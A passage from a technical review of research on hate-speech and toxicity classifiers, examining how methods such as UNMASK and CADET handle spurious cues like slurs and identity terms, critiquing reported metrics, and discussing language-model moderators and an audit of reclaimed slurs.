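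A cue may predict the label without influencing the classifier, so the next stage uses paired edits. GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The rule's own code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. A cue counts as exploited if the edits lower the classifier's score for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. All ten passed, with these effects for BERT:

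| Pattern | Average drop in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 points |
| Seven patterns about race, religion, sexual orientation, racism or sexism | 43.0 to 52.1 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 points |
| Interjections | 24.3 points |

These figures are upper limits, because each edit tried to remove every listed pattern in the comment. If a comment called Muslims idiots, the whole drop counted toward both the religious term and the insult. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, interjections had no significant effect on BERT, so Ravuru and Srivastava left them out of its retraining.

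Finally, each remaining rule splits the training comments into four groups, by whether the pattern is present and whether the comment is toxic. The program takes an equal number of comments from each group, pools them across rules, and retrains BERT's last layer. The table compares the result with ways of finding cues that use fewer resources, with the same retraining method for each.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
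|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Associated words that pass the statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| Language model's proposals, untested | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

An earlier study reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so automatic discovery worked about as well. The lower average accuracy means about 2,100 more errors on the 133,782 test comments.

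The value of the edits is less clear. Worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with all ten rules instead of nine, a one-point difference that is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. RoBERTa did slightly better with all ten. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from proposing and filtering the cues.

The details of the retraining also matter. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports only 58.0%, no better than ordinary training, for a version of deep feature reweighting that takes hand-labelled groups from the training data. UNMASK, however, also takes its groups from the training data.

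Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the pipeline misses biases of topic and style that can't be written as a line of code, since every cue must take that form. It could find a list of slurs, but probably not a hostile tone or a dialect.

### Fewer wrong flags, more missed attacks

Ravuru and Srivastava also gave their cues to the small bias-only model in a product of experts, the method Zhou and colleagues had used to discount swear words. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's cues, lower than the 69.3% reached with the ten most associated words.

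The evaluation covers 16 groups of comments, one toxic and one harmless for each of eight identities mentioned. UNMASK's cues made BERT 0.1 to 6.1 points more accurate on all eight harmless groups and 0.9 to 5.9 points less accurate on all eight toxic groups, compared with the average of the three sources of cues that need fewer resources.

This pattern results from the cues the small model is given. The ten most associated words are all insults, while most of UNMASK's rules concern identity. In UNMASK's version, a mention of Muslims is enough to shift the small model's prediction towards "toxic", so BERT learns less from toxic comments that mention Muslims and more from harmless ones that do. When BERT is used alone after training, it is therefore less likely to flag any comment that mentions Muslims, so it wrongly flags fewer harmless comments but misses more real attacks.

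Averaged over the 16 groups, accuracy was 77.6% with UNMASK's cues, 78.0% to 78.2% with the cues that take less work to find, and 77.7% with ordinary training. The product of experts thus raised the worst group's accuracy mainly by lowering accuracy in other groups. A platform concerned mainly about wrongful removal might still prefer UNMASK's cues, even though they rank lower on worst-group accuracy.

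### Are insults different from sentiment words?

UNMASK's treatment of derogatory terms is questionable. These terms had the largest effect of all the cues, and the pipeline treats them as spurious, just like the word "Muslim". Ravuru and Srivastava take the opposite view of sentiment words in film reviews, where their lists of predictive words also include "stupid". They argue that sentiment words predict the label because those words express what the task measures.

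They support this with another set of edits. Removing lists of sentiment words from IMDb reviews changed BERT's score by only 0.7 points on average, so the pipeline classed none of the lists as exploited. The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so GPT-4o expressed the same opinion in other words, and BERT apparently still recognized it. The test measures whether a classifier depends on particular words, so it can't show whether those words are legitimate evidence.

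In the same test, the 67-point drop for insults has two possible explanations. Either the edited comments were still toxic and BERT recognises contempt mainly by words like "idiot", which is a fault, or the edits softened the comments and a drop was justified. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited CivilComments examples had kept their label, which favours the first explanation. But the reviewer checked only five edits for each pattern, too few to settle the question for derogatory terms.

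Whichever explanation is right, insults aren't fundamentally different from sentiment words when the label is toxicity. Calling someone an idiot is rude, and rudeness is part of what "toxic" usually means. Both kinds of word also have innocent uses, as when people complain about a stupid phone or enjoy a stupid comedy. Insults do differ when the label is hate speech, because "idiot" doesn't attack a group.

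Estimating a word's effect isn't enough to determine whether it is a spurious cue either. Bansal and Sharma estimated that "racist" raises the probability of a toxic label in CivilComments by 14.6 percentage points and "gay" by 22.3. They treat the first as a legitimate effect and the second as possible annotator bias. That seems reasonable, but it depends on their understanding of toxicity, because judged by the estimates alone, "gay" would be better evidence of toxicity than "racist".

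### What CivilComments measures

The worst-group scores for UNMASK and for Zhou and Zhu's method all come from a version of CivilComments with groups based on identity mentions. None of the 16 groups consists of harmless comments with slurs, swearing or a hostile tone. A classifier could flag every such comment and still get a good worst-group score if few of them mentioned an identity. About 60% of the training comments mention no identity.

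After ordinary training, BERT's worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, so retraining had to catch more of these comments to raise worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Most concern about identity terms is about harmless comments being wrongly flagged, which these scores do not directly measure.

Jo and colleagues argue that the main imbalance in this benchmark is between toxic and harmless comments, not between identities. Only about 11% of the training comments are toxic. The share is 9% among comments that mention Christians and 31% among those that mention Black people. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones for every identity, so a classifier given only the identity mentions would flag nothing. By contrast, in Waterbirds, a standard image benchmark, only 56 of 1,113 training pictures of waterbirds have a land background, so the background nearly determines the label.

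Much of the improvement on CivilComments may therefore come from showing the classifier equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, which every balanced set of groups does. Results with cues that take less work to find also suggest this. Groups based on the ten most associated words raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 64.8%, even though those words include no identity terms, but results varied by about seven points between runs. Retraining on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, without any cues, would show how much the cues contribute.

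### Label noise

Jo and colleagues also flipped a random share of the CivilComments training labels to test how wrong labels affect each method. Automatic feature reweighting retrains the last layer with extra weight on comments that the first classifier got wrong. Optimal transport reweighting, their own method, gives more weight to training comments that resemble a small reference set with known groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

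| Labels flipped | Group DRO | Automatic feature reweighting | Optimal transport reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69.0% | 66.2% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 57.6% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 57.2% | 65.4% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 50.1% | 63.3% | 63.1% |

Group DRO is harmed most because it concentrates on the group with the highest loss, and mislabelled comments have high losses. This problem is worse because toxic comments are rare. If the original labels are correct, nearly half of the comments labelled toxic are actually harmless after 10% of labels are flipped, and more than three-quarters are after 30% are flipped. Group DRO then concentrates on groups that consist mostly of errors.

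Automatic feature reweighting also targets comments with high losses, but noisy labels hurt it much less. Jo and colleagues explain that, when labels are noisy, tuning on clean validation data leads to nearly equal weights within each class, so the method does little more than balance toxic and harmless comments. That is further evidence that the balance between the two classes matters most on CivilComments.

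Groups based on slurs would probably be harder to balance. Annotators labelled 97% of the tweets with slurs in Founta and colleagues' dataset as toxic, so the group of harmless tweets with slurs would be tiny. Harmless tweets that annotators had mislabelled would be in the toxic group, and balancing would teach the classifier to repeat the mistake.

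## Separating style and target from intent inside the model

Balancing works only if every group has enough correctly labelled posts, and harmless posts with slurs are scarce. Another approach, disentanglement, changes the classifier's input. A language model such as RoBERTa converts a post into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that mixes information about topic, style, target and intent. Disentanglement splits this vector into parts that each carry one factor. If the split succeeds and the classifier uses only the intent part, a slur can change the style part without changing the decision.

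A group at Arizona State University developed four related systems that take this approach between 2023 and 2026. PEACE, CATCH and HateWATCH were meant to work across platforms. The latest, CADET, is meant to work across styles, so it is the most relevant to slurs and hostile tone.

### PEACE: hostile tone as a signal

Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) argued in *PEACE* that negative sentiment and aggression are causal cues, present in hateful content on every platform, and that a classifier should therefore use them. PEACE contains two RoBERTa models that other researchers had trained to recognise sentiment and aggression, and these stay frozen while the hate classifier trains. For each word in a post, a small network combines the attention that the two models give it into a single weight. PEACE then multiplies the hate classifier's representation of the word by that weight.

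The team trained PEACE on one of five datasets at a time and tested it on the other four. PEACE averaged a macro-F1 of 0.70 over the 20 combinations, against 0.64 for HateBERT, a version of BERT further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Without the two cues, scores fell by 5% to 13%, and aggression usually contributed more than sentiment.

CADET treats style as a nuisance, while PEACE uses aggression as a cue for hate. These assumptions about hostile tone are nearly opposite, although Sheth and Liu worked on both systems. Aggression helps predict hate on several platforms, which supports PEACE's assumption, but this could also happen if all five datasets consisted mainly of crude attacks. PEACE made more errors on Facebook comments labelled offensive, many of them implicit, than on calls for violence, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment and aggression are less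 useful when hatred is implied. They did not test whether PEACE labels harmless posts as hateful when they sound aggressive.

### CATCH and HateWATCH: removing the target

CATCH, which Sheth and colleagues published next, splits RoBERTa's vector in two. One part is trained on target labels to predict which kind of group the post is about, such as a race or a religion. The other is trained to predict whether the post is hateful, and the hate classifier uses only this part. A decoder, a network that turns vectors back into text, must reconstruct the post from both parts, so neither can keep only what its own task needs. The reasoning is that the groups users attack vary between platforms, while the core of hate stays the same.

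CATCH averaged a macro-F1 of 0.66 on platforms it had not trained on, compared with 0.62 for PEACE and 0.61 for HateBERT. GPT-4, prompted with a few examples from each platform, averaged 0.65. But CATCH did worse than HateBERT on posts from the platform used for training, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.89.

Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a post's target is part of what makes it hate speech. A classifier with no information about the target could not apply HateCheck's definition or Meta's policy. CATCH probably keeps some of that information in its second part, which would help its accuracy but would mean the split is incomplete.

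CATCH also needs target labels, which most datasets lack. HateWATCH, from Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement*, guesses the target category instead. Training pulls together the vectors of posts with the same guessed category and pushes the others apart. It gives each guess a weight of

$$w=1-\frac{H}{\log C}$$

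where *H* is the entropy of the predicted probabilities and *C* is the number of categories. A guess spread evenly over all categories gets a weight of 0, and a completely confident one gets a weight of 1.

Over 16 combinations of training and test platforms, HateWATCH averaged 0.66 and PEACE 0.65. CATCH averaged only 0.18 because the 12 combinations without target labels counted as zero. On the four combinations where CATCH could run, it averaged 0.71 and HateWATCH 0.69. So guessing the target lowers the average only slightly, but removing the target also brought only a small gain over PEACE.

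### How CADET works

Zhao and colleagues designed CADET around a causal graph with four hidden factors: the writer's motivation *M*, the target *T*, the style *S*, and the context *U*, which covers the platform's rules, its users and the political climate. Context influences the other three, which produce the post. The label depends on context and on a separate "true" motivation *M*\*, which context doesn't influence. Style has no arrow to the label, which builds in the assumption that a slur never makes a post hateful.

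CADET begins with RoBERTa's vector for the post and derives four smaller representations from it. Those for context and motivation are continuous. For example,

$$z_u=\mu_u+\sigma_u\odot\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

where two small networks compute the mean *μ<sub>u</sub>* and spread *σ<sub>u</sub>* from the post, and ε is random noise. Those for target and style are categories. The style category has two values, explicit and implicit.

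In "Kick the [slur] out of the country", the motivation would be to exclude a group, the target would be the group the slur refers to, and the style would be explicit. The context might be a lightly moderated forum.

CADET next merges the context into each of the other three representations, then tries to make it unrecoverable from the result. For each merged representation, an adversary network makes a guess *ẑ<sub>u</sub>* at the context. The adversarial loss is the squared error of these guesses:

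$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\sum_{i\in\{m,t,s\}}\big\|\hat z_u^{(i)}-z_u\big\|^2$$

The adversary learns to minimize this loss. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient passed to the rest of the network, which then learns to increase the loss. Ideally, the adversary can do no better than guess.

The hate classifier *C<sub>h</sub>* reads only the motivation, so its prediction is *C<sub>h</sub>*(*z<sub>m</sub>*). Other classifiers predict the target and the style from their own representations. An orthogonality loss discourages the four representations from pointing in similar directions. For each pair, it projects both into a common space and adds the squared cosine of the angle between them:

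$$o_{ij}=\left(\frac{p_i\cdot p_j}{\|p_i\|\,\|p_j\|}\right)^2$$

A decoder also rebuilds the original post from all four representations, and the reconstruction loss measures how much the rebuilt post differs from the original. Another term, the KL loss, keeps the distributions of the representations close to a standard shape.

The last two losses are where CADET deals with style. Instead of rewriting the post, as with counterfactually augmented data, it switches the style category from explicit to implicit or back and copies everything else:

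$$z_s^{\text{cf}}=1-\text{onehot}(z_s),\qquad z_i^{\text{cf}}=z_i\ \text{ for } i\in\{m,t,u\}$$

The counterfactual loss penalises any resulting change in the hate prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}=\big\|C_h(z_m)-C_h(z_m^{\text{cf}})\big\|^2$$

This is meant to enforce a version of counterfactual invariance. The cycle loss goes further by having CADET decode the switched version into text, encode that text again, switch the style back, and compare the result with the original post. If the switch had altered the message, the original would be hard to recover.

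Training minimises a weighted sum of nine losses. Zhao and colleagues found it hard to optimise them all at once, so they phased some in. For instance, the reconstruction weight rises over the first five epochs, and the orthogonality loss starts after the second epoch.

### Results in both directions

The experiments use four datasets. IsHate and Latent Hatred mark implicit hate. AbuseEval, a collection of tweets, marks implicit abuse, a broader class than hate. DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to get past a classifier. Zhao and colleagues trained each system on the explicit part of a dataset and tested it on the implicit part, then did the reverse. The table gives the F1 scores for CADET and four of the ten systems they compared it with.

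| Training → test | Dataset | BERT | HateBERT | PEACE | HateWATCH | CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit → implicit | IsHate | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Explicit → implicit | Latent Hatred | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Explicit → implicit | AbuseEval | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Explicit → implicit | DynaHate | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Implicit → explicit | IsHate | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
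| Implicit → explicit | Latent Hatred | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Implicit → explicit | AbuseEval | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Implicit → explicit | DynaHate | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

CADET has the best score in every row. When trained on explicit hate, it averages 0.815, compared with 0.70 for HateWATCH, the next best. The gaps look too large to be chance, but much depends on what the test sets contain.

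### Where the harmless posts are

The team released its data on Hugging Face as the *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)*, and the page lists the size and hateful share of each part. In AbuseEval, the most lopsided dataset, the explicit part used for training has 2,353 posts, 98.8% of them abusive, which leaves about 28 harmless ones. In the implicit part used for testing, 86% of the posts are harmless.

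A classifier trained on such data can reach almost perfect training accuracy by labelling every post abusive. If it did the same on the implicit test, its precision would be 0.14, its recall 1.00 and its F1 0.25. BERT, RoBERTa and two similar models have exactly these scores. Zhao and colleagues interpret this pattern as reliance on surface cues, but a shortage of harmless training posts is enough to explain it.

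The figures also show that what the paper calls macro-F1 is, at least for BERT, F1 for the hateful class alone. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of zero on harmless posts, so its macro-F1 would be 0.12, not 0.25.

F1 for the hateful class doesn't count the harmless posts a system correctly leaves unflagged, so a system that flags everything scores well when most of the test set is hateful. The published precision and recall, together with the sizes of the test sets, give a rough count of the harmless posts each system flagged. DynaHate's explicit test has 1,447 hateful posts and 759 harmless ones. CADET's recall of 0.93 means it caught about 1,346 of the hateful posts, and its precision of 0.88 means it flagged about 1,530 posts in total. It therefore flagged about 184 of the harmless posts, or 24%.

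In the table below, the last two columns give the share of hateful posts flagged, followed by the share of harmless posts flagged.

| Test set | Harmless posts | F1 from flagging everything | BERT | CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate, implicit | 3,153 | 0.81 | 100% / 93% | 95% / 6% |
| Latent Hatred, implicit | 2,598 | 0.52 | 87% / 82% | 78% / 11% |
| AbuseEval, implicit | 1,772 | 0.25 | 100% / 100% | 67% / 5% |
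| DynaHate, implicit | 3,035 | 0.66 | 87% / 40% | 81% / 12% |
| IsHate, explicit | 374 | 0.93 | 49% / 3% | 91% / 43% |
| Latent Hatred, explicit | 88 | 0.83 | 77% / 47% | 89% / 76% |
| AbuseEval, explicit | 11 | 0.99 | 44% / about half | 100% / nearly all |
| DynaHate, explicit | 759 | 0.79 | 88% / 15% | 93% / 24% |

The explicit tests give little support for CADET. Flagging every post would match or beat it on three of the four datasets. On Latent Hatred, CADET flagged 89% of the hateful posts and 76% of the harmless ones, and it distinguished them less well than BERT did. On AbuseEval, its precision, recall and F1 are exactly those of a program that flags every post. On DynaHate, CADET and BERT each made about 285 errors, but CADET missed fewer attacks and wrongly flagged more harmless posts.

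CADET's average F1 over the four explicit tests is little better than the 0.88 that flagging everything would give. The average is 0.91 in the paper's results table and 0.885 in its text, which gives the AbuseEval score as 0.90 instead of 0.99.

CADET's results on the implicit tests are much more impressive. On DynaHate, it flagged 12% of the harmless posts, compared with BERT's 40%, and caught nearly as many of the hateful posts as BERT did. BERT was not flagging everything, and a different threshold probably couldn't close the whole gap. This result is the best evidence that CADET improves on ordinary training.

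The cause of the improvement is less clear. CADET's training used a balanced sampler and gave extra weight to the rarer class. The paper says that the other systems used the same data and their recommended settings, but it doesn't mention balancing for them. On CivilComments, balancing toxic and harmless comments seemed to account for much of the gain from more elaborate methods. Training an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with the same sampler and class weights would show how much of CADET's improvement comes from disentanglement. Even with balancing, the AbuseEval result is surprising, because CADET would have had to learn to classify 95% of the harmless test tweets correctly from about 28 harmless training tweets.

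### Problems with the comparison

Some of the scores for the other systems can't be right as printed. HateBERT has a recall of 0.46 on AbuseEval's explicit test, or about 266 of the 578 abusive tweets. The test has only 11 harmless tweets, so even if HateBERT flagged all of them, its precision would be about 0.96, but the paper gives 0.48. The scores of PEACE and HateWATCH on that test are impossible for the same reason. The printed scores might be averages over both classes. If so, the table compares two different measures, and the gap between 0.99 and 0.70 means little.

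HateBERT's score of 0.51 on DynaHate's explicit posts is also hard to believe. HateBERT is BERT with extra training on abusive text, and BERT scored 0.90 on the same test. PEACE scored 0.53, even though it builds on RoBERTa, which also scored 0.90.

ShieldGemma's precision, recall and F1 are identical in both directions on Latent Hatred, AbuseEval and DynaHate, although the two directions use different test posts. On AbuseEval, one test is 14% abusive and the other 98%, so a precision of 0.25 with a recall of 0.31 isn't possible on both. The tenth system, Llama Prompt Guard 2, scored at or near zero everywhere. It is designed to detect attempts to manipulate a language model, such as hidden instructions, not hate speech. Llama Guard would have been the relevant Meta model.

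The paper describes IsHate as 29,116 posts, but the released parts contain 62,022. The number of harmless posts is almost unchanged, at just under 18,000, but the number of implicit hateful posts rises from about 1,200 to about 32,500. The extra posts are probably machine-made variants, because Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023) released IsHate with a field that records how each message was augmented. If so, the test contains many near-copies of the same attacks and offers less evidence than its size suggests. A classifier trained on the implicit part could also learn that altered text is hateful, which might be why BERT, trained on that part, caught only 49% of explicit hate.

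### A style switch that leaves the prediction unchanged

The counterfactual loss, which is meant to make CADET ignore style, is zero as printed. The style switch copies the motivation representation unchanged, so *z<sub>m</sub>*<sup>cf</sup> equals *z<sub>m</sub>*. Since this representation is the hate classifier's only input, the prediction is the same before and after the switch, even if the representation encodes every slur in the post.

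A loss that is always zero cannot affect training, yet Zhao and colleagues report that removing this one hurt performance more than removing any other single loss. The table shows some of their ablations, in which they retrained CADET without one or more losses.

| Losses removed | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Reconstruction | 0.78 | 0.86 |
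| Target | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Orthogonality | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Reconstruction and KL | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual and reconstruction | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Target, style, orthogonality, adversarial and reconstruction | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Those five, counterfactual and cycle | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The released code may compute something other than the printed formula. For instance, it might decode the switched version into text and extract a new motivation from that, which would make the loss meaningful. But Zhao and colleagues printed the same two formulas in a workshop version of the paper, so a typing error seems unlikely. Alternatively, dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could make two passes over the same input differ slightly. The loss would then reward stable predictions in general, which has nothing to do with style.

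Chance could also explain the 24-point drop, because the ablation results are hard to reconcile. Removing the reconstruction loss lowers F1 by 13 points, but removing both it and the KL loss doesn't lower F1 at all. Removing five losses together lowers F1 by about 6 points, less than removing any one of the four that appear separately in the table. Removing the counterfactual and cycle losses as well leaves an F1 of 0.89, much better than removing the counterfactual loss alone.

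The full model's scores match the results on AbuseEval's explicit test. Because that test has only 11 harmless tweets, precision stays at about 0.98 whatever the classifier does, and F1 just reflects how many tweets it flags. A version that flags 61% of them scores 0.75 and one that flags all of them scores 0.99, but these scores don't show which is better at telling abusive tweets from harmless ones. If the share of tweets that CADET flags varies a lot between training runs, that variation alone might produce the same ablation results. The paper doesn't report a range across runs for the ablations.

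### What the "motivation" part learns

Without a working counterfactual loss, little in CADET keeps style out of the motivation representation, since the adversary is meant to remove context rather than style. Motivation is unlabeled, so the model learns this representation from the hate label. If slurs predict that label in the training data, encoding them lowers the loss, just as it does in ordinary training.

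The orthogonality loss does compare motivation with style, but two representations can be at right angles and still carry the same information. Suppose each records only whether a post contains a slur. The motivation projection is (1, 0) for posts with a slur and (−1, 0) for posts without one, and the style projection is (0, 1) and (0, −1) respectively. The two are always at right angles, so the loss is zero, yet each can be computed exactly from the other. Sreekumar and Boddeti's requirement of statistical independence would rule this out.

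The style labels are also of doubtful use. On DynaHate, Zhao and colleagues separated explicit from implicit posts by whether they contained slurs or similar epithets. Every post in the explicit training set therefore has the same style label, which CADET can predict without using the text. CADET can't learn the difference between two styles from labels that never vary, although Zhao and colleagues argue that having only two styles lets the method generalise even when the training data contains one. CADET's most convincing result comes from this dataset, so something other than the separation of style probably caused it.

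For the other three datasets, the Hugging Face page lists a second style label, which marks a post as explicit if the average of six Perspective scores is at least 0.4. By that measure, only 17% of the posts in AbuseEval's explicit training part are explicit. If CADET learned style from this label, it also learned Perspective's errors, such as scores that are too high for African American English.

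Context has no label. Latent Hatred and AbuseEval each come only from Twitter, so a system trained on either has no differences between platforms to learn from. Sheth and colleagues warn in their HateWATCH paper that trying to disentangle factors without supervision produces the wrong factors.

Zhao and colleagues plot the four representations in two dimensions as evidence that the separation works. Hateful and harmless posts form distinct clusters in the motivation plot and overlap in the others. These clusters are expected because only the motivation representation feeds the hate classifier, and they don't show that it is free of style. A better test would train a small classifier to predict style from the motivation representation. If that classifier did no better than chance, the separation would be credible.

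*Learn from Failure* (2025), a method for detecting implicit hate, works without naming the factors. It uses an ordinarily trained classifier's mistakes to infer which spurious attribute each post has, then trains a new model to give similar representations to posts with the same label but opposite attributes. The paper reports better transfer between implicit hate datasets than earlier methods. But like the other methods that learn from a classifier's mistakes, it could treat a correct prediction on a mislabelled post as an error.

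### Rewriting crude attacks politely

One of CADET's tests changes the style of a post but keeps its message. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicit hateful tweets using insinuation, stereotypes or coded language, with instructions to keep the same target and not soften the prejudice. People then checked the rewrites and kept 375. Each system was trained only on explicit hate and then classified these rewrites.

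| System | Reported F1 | Implied share caught |
|---|---|---|
| CADET | 0.76 | 61% |
| HateWATCH | 0.68 | 52% |
| PEACE | 0.63 | 46% |
| HateBERT | 0.56 | 39% |

The right-hand column assumes that the test contained only hateful posts, as the description suggests. Every flag is then correct, so an F1 of *F* corresponds to a recall of *F*/(2 − *F*). The scores can't be macro-F1, although the paper calls them that, because macro-F1 would normally be at most 0.5 on a test with no harmless posts.

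CADET caught more polite hate than the three other systems, but a system that flagged everything would have caught all of it. BERT and RoBERTa, which flagged nearly everything on two of the implicit test sets, are missing from the reported comparison. The test therefore can't distinguish a classifier that ignores style from one that flags too much. GPT-4 also rewrote hateful statements as harmless ones, to check that the systems weren't flagging all rewritten text, but the team used these only for quality control and didn't include them in the scores. Reporting how many of them each system flagged would have made the test much more informative.

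The scores also cover only the rewritten versions. Zhao and colleagues describe the loss from rewriting as minimal, but measuring it would require scores for the same 375 posts before GPT-4 changed them. A system that caught 61% of the rewritten posts would be sensitive to style if it had caught 98% of the originals, but not if it had caught 61% of those too.

No other team appears to have repeated these experiments or published a response to them.

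### Harmless posts with slurs

None of the four systems has published results on HateCheck. None of the papers reports errors on reclaimed or quoted slurs either, even though two of the test sets contain many harmless posts with slurs.

DynaHate's explicit test set consists of posts selected because they contain a slur or epithet. CADET wrongly flagged about 24% of the set's 759 harmless posts, and BERT about 15%. Both had trained on posts without slurs, so neither could have learned from that data that slurs predict hate. The comparison therefore can't show how CADET behaves when slurs do predict hate in its training data, but it gives no sign that separating style protects harmless speakers.

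The other is HateWATCH's Reddit data, which comes from a corpus built to study how people use slurs online. It has 39,811 comments, of which Sheth and colleagues counted 38.6% as hateful. To do well on it, a classifier has to tell derogatory uses of a slur from other uses. Guessing at random would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49.

| Training data | HateBERT | PEACE | HateWATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
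| YouTube | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| The slur corpus | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Among classifiers trained on other platforms, HateWATCH did best on average, but it was never far above chance. All three systems reached about 0.9 after training on comments from the corpus itself. Some of that gain comes from sharing communities and annotators with the test comments. Still, HateBERT, which is not designed to separate style or target from intent, learned the distinction slightly better than HateWATCH when its training data contained thousands of correctly labelled harmless slurs.

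## Language models as moderators

The classifiers described so far learn which uses of a slur are hateful from thousands of labelled posts. A language model can instead apply a written policy included in its prompt, with no further training. A platform could add a sentence to the policy allowing reclaimed and quoted slurs, and perhaps avoid the dependence on style without training on edited posts, balancing groups or using a special loss.

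### From labelled examples to written policies

*xList-Hate* (2026) describes a move from predictions learned from labelled data to predictions produced by prompting. Platforms can use two kinds of language model for moderation. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o follow the instructions in the prompt. Guard models such as ShieldGemma are trained further to judge whether text is safe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts unsafe text into 14 hazard categories, including one for content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race.

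A written policy can leave difficult cases unresolved. ShieldGemma's standard hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to protected groups. If a Black writer greets friends with the n-word, both clauses seem to apply. Llama Guard's definition is clearer here because the greeting demeans nobody, but the model may still have learned in training to associate the word with harm.

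### The retirement of Perspective API

Platforms that rely on Perspective have to choose a replacement soon. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw handled requests for access and higher quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues note in their audit of commercial services that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day in 2021 and that its customers included the *New York Times*.

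The closure also affects research. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) discuss it as a loss of measurement infrastructure. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, used Perspective scores to mark posts as explicit or implicit, and from January nobody will be able to label new posts the same way.

Even while Perspective was available, researchers did not agree on which of its scores to compare with a hate speech label. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which also tests GPT-5.1, uses the identity attack score as the closest match. Other comparisons use the general toxicity score, which makes Perspective look more sensitive to rudeness than the identity attack score would.

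### An audit of reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tested possible successors on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur (the f-word) and a slur against women (the b-word). Nearly all the posts came from Twitter or DynaHate. At least five members of the targeted community had judged each post.

The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to their group and say whether the slur expressed pride, was reclaimed for use within the group, or did neither. Chance and Chang merged the first two answers into "reclaimed" and treated "neither" as "derogatory". The majority label was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts.

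They tested four guard models, each paired with a related general model, and used Perspective's identity attack score as a baseline. The last column shows which model in each pair had the higher F1 for reclaimed use.

| Developer | General model | Guard model | Higher F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Omni-Moderation | General, marginally |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 | Guard, by 0.01 |
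| Google | Gemma 2 9B | ShieldGemma 9B | Guard |
| Allen Institute for AI | WildLlama 7B | WildGuard | General |

Special training for moderation made no consistent difference. Perspective ranked near the bottom. F1 was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word among both general and guard models.

The models agreed poorly with the annotators' majority vote, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 over all the posts, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the n-word, nearly every score was below zero, and the highest was Llama 3's 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would be 59% accurate, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

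WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one, for an accuracy of 37%. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, and usually assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to the same hate category. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory posts with the b-word hate scores close to zero.

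These results fit the suspicion that the models react to the slur itself, but the audit can't establish it. Every post contained a slur, so there was no version without one for comparison. The labels also cause problems:

- **The author's identity.** The annotators assumed an in-group author, but the basic prompt did not mention this, and neither did the inputs to the guard models. The same assumption made a large difference to annotators' judgements in Dorn and colleagues' study.
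- **Posts that are neither reclaimed nor derogatory.** A post that quotes a slur to report it, or discusses its history, may be neither. The audit counts it as derogatory.
- **"Unsafe" as "derogatory".** Llama Guard 3 can flag a post for sexual content or a threat that has nothing to do with how the writer uses the slur. Chance and Chang count any such flag as a "derogatory" verdict.
- **A different purpose.** WildGuard judges whether a request to a chatbot is harmful, and a tweet is not a request.

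OpenAI's Omni-Moderation service normally returns scores, but Chance and Chang report that it also produced labels and written explanations. These may have come from the general model behind the service, which would explain why its results were so close to GPT-4o's.

The sample is small, and the models date from about 2024. The human labels are also uncertain. Most judgements in the original annotation were that the use was derogatory, but most posts count as reclaimed under the majority labels used here. The balance evidently depends on which question the labels come from and how researchers combine the answers.

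### Adding definitions to the prompt

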